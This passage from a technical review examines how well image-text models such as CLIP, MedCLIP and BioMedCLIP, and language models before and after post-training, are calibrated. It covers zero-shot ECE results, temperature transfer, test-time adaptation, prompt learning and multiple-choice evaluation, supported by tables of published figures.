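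The paper reports 1,638 runs, of which only 126 are zero-shot. These cover 42 model-dataset pairs, each run with three random seeds. Most of the rest use prompt tuning, which replaces the wording of the prompt with numbers learned from labelled images, here 16 per class. The paper's general conclusion that medical models are better calibrated than CLIP is based on averages over several methods. Most of those methods use labelled images, so the conclusion isn't directly about zero-shot use.

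Zero-shot calibration was poor. ECE with 20 bins was at least 0.10 in 35 of the 42 pairings. All eight models were evaluated on the retinal test, which involves grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy. The values in the table are averages over four datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 12.5% | 20.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 8.3% | 28.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8.6% | 24.3% |
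| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 11.2% | 25.9% |
| MedCLIP | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| QuiltNet | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| BioMedCLIP | 57.1% | 12.8% |
| PLIP | 57.3% | 14.5% |

Random guessing would be right about 21% of the time, since one dataset has four grades and the others have five. Six of the eight models did worse, probably because most of the patients are healthy and a model that favours one of the rarer grades is nearly always wrong. In the EyePACS dataset, up to 74% of the images show no retinopathy, so BioMedCLIP's accuracy of 70.5% there is no better than answering "no retinopathy" every time.

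All four medical models have lower ECEs than all four CLIP models. MedCLIP has the lowest, but it is right less than 10% of the time. On EyePACS, it must have given the five grades almost equal probabilities on nearly every image. Its accuracy there was 3.5% and its ECE was 16.6%. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so MedCLIP's average confidence was at most its accuracy plus its ECE, or 20.1%. With five grades, the top answer always has a confidence of at least 20%. The same calculation limits average confidence to 20.1% on two of the other datasets and 25.1% on the one with four grades.

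MedCLIP's "best" ECE on retinal images is the difference between its accuracy and the 20% confidence of a uniform guess. Its confidences don't help users find its errors because they are nearly all the same. A user could at least see from a 20% confidence that the model is close to guessing, which is better than a wrong prediction with high confidence.

On chest X-rays, Sharifdeen and colleagues single out MedCLIP as particularly badly calibrated. They take this as evidence that medical pretraining doesn't guarantee good calibration, and point to BioMedCLIP's much larger and broader training data. A simpler explanation is that MedCLIP probably gave the classes nearly equal probabilities, which would make it severely underconfident on a task it does fairly well. On the COVIDX dataset, it had a zero-shot accuracy of 78.8% and an ECE of 28.7%. Subtracting the ECE from the accuracy gives 50.1%,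 almost exactly the confidence of a uniform guess between two classes. On RSNA18, the same subtraction gives 33.6%, close to a uniform guess among three. Li and colleagues saw similarly flat probabilities when they applied a softmax to CLIP's cosines without a multiplier. If something like that happened here, the high ECE reflects how the evaluators converted similarities into probabilities more than what MedCLIP learned from X-rays.

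A model's ECE on one dataset was a poor guide to its ECE on another, even when both datasets contained the same kind of image. BioMedCLIP's ECE was 10.7% on COVIDX and 29.5% on RSNA18. PLIP's ranged from 2.8% to 29.2% on the four retinal datasets. Although PLIP was trained on pathology images, its zero-shot accuracy on one of the retinal datasets was 78.8%, slightly higher than its accuracy after prompt tuning. This surprising result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

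Prompt tuning with labelled examples raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on retinal images from 8.6% to 69.2% and lowered its ECE from 24.3% to 4.4%. But when Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned the prompt on one retinal dataset and tested it on the other three, accuracy fell to 32.9% and ECE rose to 33.7%, higher than the zero-shot ECE.

They also checked whether the best calibration method on one dataset was still the best on another. For each model, they ranked seven methods by ECE on the dataset used for tuning and again on a new one, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06. Rankings of only seven methods are noisy, so a single comparison could easily miss moderate agreement, but an average this close to zero suggests there was little agreement. A hospital that chose a method by its ECE on someone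 else's images would have done about as well by choosing at random.

### Limits of the comparisons

These surveys compare models that others had already trained, so several things usually differ at once. SigLIP differs from CLIP in both its loss and its training data. ViTamin differs in both architecture and data, so its high ECE could come from either or from their combination. The comparison of ViT-L/14 models holds the encoder fixed, but the teams that trained them may also have made different choices about training length, batch size and image processing.

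Separating these causes would require training the same model repeatedly and changing one thing each time. Minderer and colleagues did this for BiT. When they held the number of training steps constant, using more pretraining images had no significant effect on ECE, while training for more steps on the same data made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. Because they fine-tuned every BiT model on ImageNet before testing it, their results are weak evidence about zero-shot use. The equivalent experiment for CLIP would be expensive, but it would show whether LAION's captions, its images or something else about those models raised their ECE.

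The number of models in a survey can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the 84 zero-shot models in the extended study share training data, code or an architecture, and a flaw in one dataset would affect every model trained on it. The sample size for judging how training data affects calibration is therefore closer to the number of independent datasets, perhaps half a dozen.

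The test sets also overlap. The 79 datasets that Minderer and colleagues used are ImageNet, three newer collections with ImageNet's classes, and 75 versions of ImageNet with artificial corruptions such as blur. All seven test sets in the studies by Tu and colleagues are also ImageNet or close relatives. Good calibration on all of them is therefore much weaker evidence of good calibration on satellite images or product photographs than the number of test sets suggests, and the medical results show how poorly calibration can transfer to other kinds of images.

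ImageNet-A also favours CLIP in comparisons with ordinary classifiers, because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified. Classifiers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, often confidently, which raises their ECE. The ranking could well be reversed on a dataset that instead contained only images CLIP misclassified.

Finally, the pretraining data may contain some of the test images. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, as did the hundreds of millions of images in LAION and CommonPool. A model that has seen a test image with an accurate caption is more likely to classify it correctly, and probably with higher confidence. This could raise or lower ECE, depending on which increases more, accuracy or confidence. Either way, the measured ECE would be misleading for a user with new images. A larger test set from the same source wouldn't fix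 this, but testing on photographs taken after the pretraining data was collected would.

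## What changes the calibration of image-text models

Experiments that take one trained model and change only its temperature, prompts or test images are easier to interpret than surveys of ready-made models. They also better reflect the choices users have, since few people can retrain CLIP but anyone can reword a prompt or rescale the logits.

### One temperature for many datasets

Levine and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of nine CLIP models on ImageNet, using the prompt "a photo of {class}". They then applied these temperatures to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene dataset SUN397, with several other prompts. For comparison, they fitted temperatures on labelled images from each target dataset. The table gives mean ECEs with 10 bins. The last column shows how much of the target-fitted temperature's improvement was achieved by the ImageNet temperature.

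| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Unmodified | ImageNet temperature | Target temperature | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% | 76% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.65% | 2.96% | 0.98% | 46% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% | 89% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% | 34% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.69% | 3.06% | 1.66% | 54% |
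| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 3.88% | 2.69% | 0.80% | 39% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.67% | 2.47% | 0.88% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 26.56% | 6.18% | 3.31% | 88% |

The ImageNet temperature lowered mean ECE for every model. It helped the worst-calibrated models most, such as the two ResNet-50 models, which were trained on only 12 to 15 million image-text pairs. The models trained on two billion pairs started with ECEs below 5%, and the ImageNet temperature gave them less than half of the possible improvement. A single temperature can remove a large error that all datasets share, but not the smaller errors that differ between them.

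The best temperature was around 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, and for each model it was nearly the same on datasets with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes. Dividing the logits by 1.55 is the same as lowering CLIP's multiplier from 100 to about 65. In the earlier example with a dog, a wolf and a cat, this would lower the confidence in "dog" from 0.95 to 0.84. A plausible reason the best temperature changes so little across datasets is that the multiplier is too large for the cosine differences the model produces, and this mismatch depends more on the model than on the list of classes.

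Calibration can get worse on individual datasets even when the average improves. In the BayesVLM experiments, for example, a temperature fitted on ImageNet slightly raised the ECE of a CLIP model on Food-101.

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested transfer more widely. Their 35 image-text models include CLIP variants trained on between 3 million and 2 billion pairs, SigLIP and BLIP. They changed one property of the calibration images at a time:

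- **Label set.** Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, or on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345, greatly reduced ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.
- **Level of detail.** They fitted temperatures on broad classes such as "bag" and tested on narrow ones such as "backpack", and the reverse. ECE fell considerably in both directions, though matching levels worked slightly better.
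- **Number of images.** ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 randomly chosen images, even for ImageNet, where a sample of that size leaves out at least 950 of the 1,000 classes.
- **Prompts.** A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen prompt also worked for other prompts, including descriptions written by a language model.

Fifty images are enough because there is only one parameter to fit. Vector scaling fits separate parameters for each class and needed about 5,000 images. Vector scaling also can't transfer to a new label set, since the new classes have no fitted parameters.

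The similarity between the calibration and target images explained only part of the remaining error. The similarity between their label sets also mattered, so both are worth considering when choosing calibration data. After calibration on a different label set, the models' average confidence correlated with their accuracy at above 0.90. A user with several candidate models and no labels could therefore use average confidence to guess which model is most accurate, even if no model's confidence exactly matches its accuracy.

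### Whether a borrowed temperature is still zero-shot

Levine and colleagues argue that their method keeps CLIP zero-shot. CLIP learns its parameters from one dataset and then classifies images from others, and the temperature is one more such parameter. The user only divides the logits by the published temperature.

The argument is convincing for CIFAR-100 or SUN397. It is weaker for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch because they use ImageNet's classes, so a temperature fitted on ImageNet has already benefited from labelled examples of the test classes. The supervision also differs, because CLIP learned from web captions, while fitting the temperature requires images that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes.

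To test whether image-text pretraining produces calibrated probabilities, an evaluation must use the model's original multiplier. It can use a temperature from ImageNet if the claim is that a user without labels can obtain calibrated probabilities.

A reasonable test for the second claim is whether a user with a new task and no labels could have produced the same confidences. A temperature fitted on ImageNet passes this test, but one fitted on 50 labelled images of the new task does not, and fitting it that way would be better called "few-shot calibration". Trying several calibration datasets and reporting the one with the lowest ECE on the target also fails, because that choice requires the target's labels.

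Tu and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the names of the target classes. They asked GPT-3 to describe each class, gave the descriptions to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and fitted the temperature on one generated image per class. On four subsets of ImageNet-Sketch, this lowered the ECE, averaged over models and subsets, from 0.17 to 0.07. The subset of 17 groups of living things had the highest ECE both before (0.22) and after (0.12). Images generated from broader class names worked less well.

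Their results also suggest why a single temperature improves calibration so much. Before calibration, the average difference between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy was 16.5 percentage points, almost as large as the ECE. The two are close only if a model is mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident, and a single temperature can correct either.

Nearly all this evidence comes from images of everyday objects and scenes. It gives little reason to expect that a temperature fitted on ImageNet would work for retinal photographs, on which CLIP models were inaccurate and badly calibrated.

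### Distribution shift can reverse the benefit

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about recalibration. They tested three older image classifiers (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. All six were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, so none is a zero-shot model.

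On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling lowered to 0.016. To test the models under distribution shift, Hekler and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the newer models' accuracy fell, but so did their uncorrected ECE. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

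Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens an overconfident model's calibration but can cancel underconfidence. ECE can therefore fall without the newer models having become better at judging their own answers. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on ordinary images was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. Suppose blurring the images lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 68%. The difference shrinks to two points, although the model makes more than twice as many errors.

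Recalibration that helps on ordinary images can make calibration worse on blurred ones. Underconfidence is corrected with a temperature below 1, which raises confidence. Suppose this raises average confidence from 77% to 86% on ordinary images, matching the model's accuracy, and from 68% to 78% on blurred images, where accuracy is 70%. On blurred images, the model goes from two points underconfident to eight points overconfident.

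Hekler and colleagues observed this most clearly with EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and recalibration worsened its calibration even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The newer models still had lower ECEs than the older ones after recalibration.

These results need not conflict with the successful transfer of CLIP's temperatures, for two reasons. A classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet has a home dataset on which its confidences behave differently from anywhere else, and a temperature fitted there may reflect that difference. For zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet is one unfamiliar task among many. Tu and colleagues found a contrast of this kind in their own experiments: after temperature scaling, average ECE fell to 0.05 for the image-text models but rose to 0.15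 for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. (The rise presumably comes from the shifted test sets, since a temperature fitted on one half of ImageNet should help on the other half.)

The direction of the correction differs too. Levine and colleagues' best temperatures were above 1, so they lowered confidence. If shift makes such a model more overconfident, the correction is too weak but still helps. For an underconfident model, the correction raises confidence, and shift can then push the model further toward overconfidence. A zero-shot model that starts out underconfident could therefore have the same problem as EVA. The surveys of unmodified models include some likely candidates, such as ViTamin-Base.

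The range of tests also differs. Tu and colleagues used sketches, paintings and new photographs, but not the severe corruptions that harmed EVA most. Hekler and colleagues found that the unusual benefit of distribution shift disappeared when they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions. On corrupted versions of those images, every model's ECE rose as its accuracy fell. They suggest that the pattern on ImageNet comes from extensive pretraining on similar images rather than from the architectures.

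### Prompts with the same accuracy but different calibration

Rewording a prompt changes the text embeddings and therefore their cosine similarities with the image embeddings. *C-TPT* (Yoon et al., 2024) compared 80 prompt templates on a car-classification dataset, using the same CLIP model. Many templates gave similar accuracy but clearly different ECEs, so choosing a prompt by accuracy alone doesn't ensure good calibration.

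They looked for a property of the prompts that would predict ECE without labels. For each prompt, they computed the text embeddings $t_1, \ldots, t_N$ of all $N$ classes, their mean $\bar{t}$, and the average distance from it:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert t_i - \bar{t} \rVert.$$

Among prompts whose accuracy was within 3% of the best, those that spread the text embeddings of different classes further apart tended to have lower ECE. The correlation between this dispersion and ECE averaged −0.70 for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and −0.76 with ViT-B/16. Short prompts such as "a toy" spread the classes out and were well calibrated, while "The nearest shape in this image is" produced embeddings that clustered together regardless of the class and was badly calibrated.

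It is less clear why dispersion should help. The embeddings have length 1, so the difference between two classes' logits can't exceed 100 times the distance between their text embeddings. Tightly clustered embeddings therefore limit how confident the model can be, which could explain underconfidence but not overconfidence. The correlation is useful for choosing prompts, but it doesn't show that dispersion causes better calibration.

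This sensitivity to prompts is compatible with the finding that one temperature works for many prompts, because the effects differ in size. The ImageNet temperature removes errors of up to 20 percentage points and leaves errors of a few points, which can still vary between prompts. Yoon and colleagues used CLIP models whose average ECE was only around 5% to begin with, so differences of a few points were easy to see.

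### Why lowering entropy damages calibration

Test-time adaptation changes a model, or the way it makes predictions, while it is in use, with unlabelled test images. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) is an early and widely copied method. For each test image, it

1. makes dozens of altered copies, for example by cropping or distorting the image;
2. keeps the copies on which the model's class probabilities have low entropy, meaning that they are concentrated on few classes;
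3. averages the probabilities over these copies;
4. adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt so that the entropy of the average falls;
5. classifies the image with the adjusted prompt.

The hope is that a prompt on which the altered copies agree is more likely to give the right answer. However, entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities and not on whether the answer is right. Take two classes whose logits differ by $d$, so that the first class has the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The entropy $H$ changes with $d$ at the rate

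$$\frac{dH}{dd} = -d\,p(1-p).$$

If the first class is ahead, $d$ is positive and the rate is negative, so lowering the entropy means increasing $d$. If the second class is ahead, lowering the entropy makes $d$ more negative. In both cases the leading class gains probability, and the entropy reaches its minimum only at complete certainty.

Minimising NLL on labelled data, unlike minimising entropy, stops changing the predicted probability once it matches the frequency with which the class is correct. If the first class has predicted probability $p$ and is correct with frequency $q$, the expected NLL changes at the rate $p - q$, which is zero when $p = q$.

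Suppose a model answers two-class questions with a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Adaptation then raises the logit difference from 0.85 to 1.50 without changing any answer. Confidence rises to 0.82 and entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.47 nats. Accuracy stays at 70%, so ECE rises from zero to 0.12, and the expected NLL rises from 0.61 to 0.65.

Adaptation changes some answers, mostly for the better, but it usually raises confidence much more than accuracy. With the ViT-B/16 model, Yoon and colleagues found that TPT raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 63.7% to 65.0% but also raised ECE from 4.43% to 11.6%. On satellite images, ECE rose from 7.40% to 21.5% while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

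C-TPT adds a term that rewards dispersion of the text embeddings while TPT lowers the entropy. This brought the average ECE down to 5.13% at an accuracy of 64.8%, so C-TPT kept most of TPT's gain in accuracy but was still slightly worse calibrated than the unmodified model. With logits averaged over four prompts, C-TPT had a higher accuracy than the unmodified model (65.8% against 64.2%) and a lower ECE (4.62% against 5.82%).

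Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, isolated the effect of adaptation on confidence by looking only at images whose predicted class stayed the same. Accuracy on these images can't change, so any increase in ECE must come from the confidences. They tested four adaptation methods on ImageNet-A: TPT; TPS, which shifts the class embeddings; TDA, which stores earlier test images for comparison; and DPE, which gradually updates a typical image embedding and a typical text embedding for each class.

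| Method | Images with the same answer | Rise in confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points |
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points |

ECE often rises less than confidence does, as we would expect if some of the extra confidence corrected underconfidence in the original model.

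Adaptation often improves accuracy only slightly. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions on 15 datasets. They concluded that higher accuracy frequently came with lower trustworthiness, which in their benchmark includes calibration. With SigLIP, only one of seven methods beat the unmodified model's average accuracy on ten specialised datasets, and by only 0.2 points. The gain was much larger on ImageNet-A, where the best method raised SigLIP's accuracy from 45% to 62%. Adaptation may be worthwhile on images this hard, if users correct the model's confidences afterwards.

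### Learned prompts and classes outside their training

Prompt tuning with labelled images, which the medical benchmark also used, is often called prompt learning. CoOp, the best-known method, learns the numbers in the prompt by minimising NLL. The tuned model is no longer zero-shot for the classes in its training data (the base classes). A user can still add the names of new classes that had no training images, and many papers call this use zero-shot.

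*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models with learned prompts tended to be underconfident on the base classes and overconfident on the new ones. Temperature scaling can't fix both with a single temperature, because underconfidence calls for a temperature below 1 and overconfidence for one above 1. The table gives CoOp's average ECE over 11 datasets, and the last row shows the result with the paper's own method, distance-aware calibration.

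| Correction | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 13.84% |
| Temperature fitted on base classes | 2.57% | 12.95% |
| Temperature fitted on new classes | 13.05% | 7.56% |
| Distance-aware calibration | 2.95% | 7.00% |

Distance-aware calibration needs no images of the new classes. It measures how far the learned prompt has moved each new class away from the base classes in the embedding space. Let $D$ be the mean distance from the text embedding of a new class to its five nearest base classes in the original CLIP, and $D'$ the same distance with the learned prompt. When the model predicts that class, the method multiplies all the logits by $e^{D-D'}$. If the distance grows from 0.6 to 0.9, the factor is 0.74, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.35.

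The method slightly outperformed a temperature fitted on labelled images of the new classes, presumably because it can treat each class differently. It had little effect on prompt-learning methods that already kept the text embeddings in place, such as KgCoOp, whose ECE fell from 4.36% to 4.32%. When classifying aircraft models, CoOp still had an ECE of 17.4% after the correction.

A learned prompt can make CLIP both less accurate and less well calibrated on new classes. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports that unmodified CLIP had an average accuracy of about 74% and an ECE of 4.43% on these classes, compared with 68% and 12.45% for CoOp, which learns its prompt. CoOp raised accuracy on the base classes from 69.5% to 81.0%, but a user who needs many new classes would do better with the original prompt.

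Their remedy is to preserve more of the original model during training. One added term penalises changes in the mean and covariance of the class embeddings relative to the original CLIP, so individual classes can move but the whole set keeps roughly the same centre and spread. Another term encourages a large and consistent gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. On new classes, CoOp's ECE fell to 4.79%, close to that of unmodified CLIP, but accuracy recovered only to 69.3%.

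The size of the calibration error on base classes is less certain. Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average ECE of 6.35% for ordinary CoOp, while Wang and colleagues report 2.95% on datasets with the same names. The Aircraft dataset alone, with an ECE of 25.7%, accounts for more than a third of the higher average.

### The original model's uncertainty as a reference

Several methods correct an adapted model by comparing it with the unmodified one. This requires no labels and only one extra prediction per image. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) rescales the adapted logits so that the largest and smallest match those of zero-shot CLIP for the same image. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this is equivalent to temperature scaling with a different $T$ for each image, equal to the range of the adapted logits divided by the range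 of the zero-shot logits.

Even when the range is matched, the logits between the largest and smallest can change. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives three classes the logits 30, 29 and 20, and adaptation changes them to 30, 24 and 20. The range is 10 in both cases, so the method makes no correction, although the confidence has risen from 0.73 to nearly 1.

*Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes $z$, the average absolute difference between the original and prompt-tuned models' logits across all classes, and multiplies the tuned model's logits by a factor based on $\alpha e^{-kz}$. The further the tuned model has moved from the original, the less confident it becomes. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 allows the method to raise confidence where the two models nearly agree, so it can also correct underconfidence on the training classes. However, prompt learning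 is supposed to change the logits most where the original model was wrong, and there the method may reduce confidence that is justified.

Jiang and colleagues use entropy instead. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of an image's class probabilities, they raise the temperature for that image just enough to restore the zero-shot entropy, and they leave all other predictions alone. This never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. The table gives averages over ImageNet and ten other datasets for CLIP ViT-B/16. Without adaptation, the model has an accuracy of 64.0% and an ECE of 4.27%. DLAE is an adaptation method that adjusts the logits directly. The "one temperature" column uses a single temperature fitted on labelled source data.

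| Adaptation | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | One temperature | Range matched | Entropy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 65.4% | 9.31% | 6.31% | 7.61% | 4.67% |
| TPS | 66.1% | 24.29% | 12.77% | 20.23% | 7.39% |
| TDA | 66.4% | 7.47% | 5.87% | 6.14% | 4.36% |
| DPE | 69.9% | 17.24% | 7.24% | 11.61% | 4.50% |
| DLAE | 70.9% | 13.43% | 4.17% | 8.34% | 3.84% |

With DLAE and restored entropy, the model is about seven points more accurate than unmodified CLIP and has a slightly lower ECE, so accuracy can improve without worsening calibration. The single temperature also helped on average but was riskier on individual datasets. For TDA on ImageNet-R, it raised ECE from 1.50% to 10.95%, whereas restoring the entropy raised it to 4.48%.

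On ImageNet and four of its variants, restoring the entropy after TPT lowered ECE from 11.60% to 5.16%, but NLL only from 1.67 to 1.60. A small change in NLL is expected, because most of the NLL comes from images the model can't classify well at any temperature. By the inequality between the two measures, an ECE of 0.116 implies a calibration loss of at least 0.027 nats, which is small compared with an NLL of 1.67.

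All these methods use the original model as a reference, and that model may itself be badly calibrated. On Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, zero-shot CLIP is underconfident, with an ECE of 5.07%. DPE raised its confidence and lowered ECE to 1.69%, but restoring the entropy raised ECE again to 5.38%. If the original model were overconfident, the correction would stop at its level of overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on CLIP models that were fairly well calibrated on most of these datasets. For a model like the ResNet-50 trained on YFCC15M, which has a zero-shot ECE of 26.69%, it would make sense to correct the zero-shot logits with a temperature fitted on ImageNet before using them as a reference.

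## Language models on multiple-choice questions, before and after post-training

Most evidence on the calibration of language models comes from multiple-choice exams with one right answer per question. Researchers often test both a base model, trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, and a post-trained version of it, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. On these exams, base models are usually well calibrated and post-trained models are usually overconfident, but the measured size of the difference depends partly on how the evaluator reads the probabilities.

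### From token probabilities to ECE and NLL

Suppose a language model gets a four-option question in the answer-letter format and assigns a total probability of 0.60 to next tokens other than the answer letters, such as "The" or a line break.

| | A | B | C | D | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled over the letters | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.025 | – |

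If B is correct, the unscaled probabilities give a confidence of 0.30 and an NLL of $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$ nats. Rescaling raises the confidence to 0.75 and lowers the NLL to 0.29 nats. The NLL falls by $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ nats whichever option is correct, where 0.40 is the total probability of the letters. Rescaling does not change accuracy, but for ECE it moves this correct answer from the bin around 0.30 to the bin around 0.75.

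*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) treats the unscaled probability as a product. Here, 0.30 is the chance that the model starts its answer with an option letter (0.40) times the chance that the letter is B if it does (0.75). The paper calls the uncertainty in the first factor "format uncertainty" and in the second "answer uncertainty". In the zero-shot setting, its base Llama models looked underconfident and had a high ECE when the options were labelled with bare letters, because they tended to start their answers with something else. Adding five worked examples to the prompt fixed most of this. Writing the options as "(A)" and reading the letter after the opening bracket also narrowed the gap between zero-shot and five-shot results. A base model's high zero-shot ECE may therefore be a poor measure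 of how well it judges the options.

The evaluator also has to pick the right tokens. Many models have separate tokens for "B" and for "B" with a space before it, and reading the wrong one can miss most of the probability the model gives to B. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that such choices affect the measured confidence even on simple multiple-choice questions. Post-trained models also use a chat template, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. These models often open with a word like "Certainly" instead of the answer letter, so evaluators may write "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn and read the next token.

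Letter bias also changes the probabilities and the NLL. Suppose the model in the example gives the letter A twice the weight it should have, regardless of the text beside it. If we swap the texts of A and B, the correct text moves to A, its probability rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and the NLL falls from 0.29 to 0.11. Averaging over several option orders reduces this effect. ECE can easily miss the bias, because the model is overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers something else, and the two errors can cancel within a bin.

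Some papers compute ECE from only the top-ranked letter, and others from all four. A model that always gives its top answer 0.90 and the other letters 0.033 each, and is right 70% of the time, has a top-label ECE of 0.20. If we count every letter as a separate prediction, a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.20. The rest have a gap of 0.067, since each of those letters is correct 10% of the time. The ECE is then 0.10, half the top-label value.

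### Early results, from base models to GPT-4

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that language models such as T5 were poorly calibrated on question answering. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results with Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, calibration improved with model size. It was typically good zero-shot and better with five examples in the prompt. The team computed ECE from the top answers only, in ten equal-mass bins, but their calibration charts include every answer option.

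When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, which hurt both accuracy and calibration. Including 20 examples in the prompt didn't help. Good calibration on the usual format may therefore only mean that a model can weigh the listed options against each other, not that it can tell when all of them are wrong.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made calibration significantly worse. Average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exams hardly changed, at 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so lost knowledge didn't cause the worse calibration. OpenAI plotted the probabilities of all four options but didn't state in the plot's caption or the discussion whether the prompts contained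 worked examples, so the result is not clear evidence about zero-shot use.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) made ECE part of a standard benchmark, HELM. It tested 30 models and measured calibration alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where models choose sensible endings for short passages, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA's science questions. The prompts included five examples, so HELM's ECEs aren't zero-shot results either.

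Post-trained models also differ a lot in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Developers have published little on this since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer comparisons of models before and after post-training therefore come mainly from outside researchers, who need both versions of a model to be available for download.

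### Six pairs of models on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made such a comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They prompted the post-trained models once with the plain prompt used for the base models and once with the chat template. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the test is zero-shot. ECE uses ten equal-width bins. "Chat" in the table means the post-trained model with its template.

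| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, chat | Brier, base | Brier, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
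| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |

In all six pairs, post-training raised accuracy but worsened both ECE and the Brier score. Average ECE rose by 13.1 percentage points with the plain prompt, and the chat template added another 2.7 points. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the training itself rather than the conversational format. Earlier studies hadn't separated the two effects because they always tested post-trained models in chat form.

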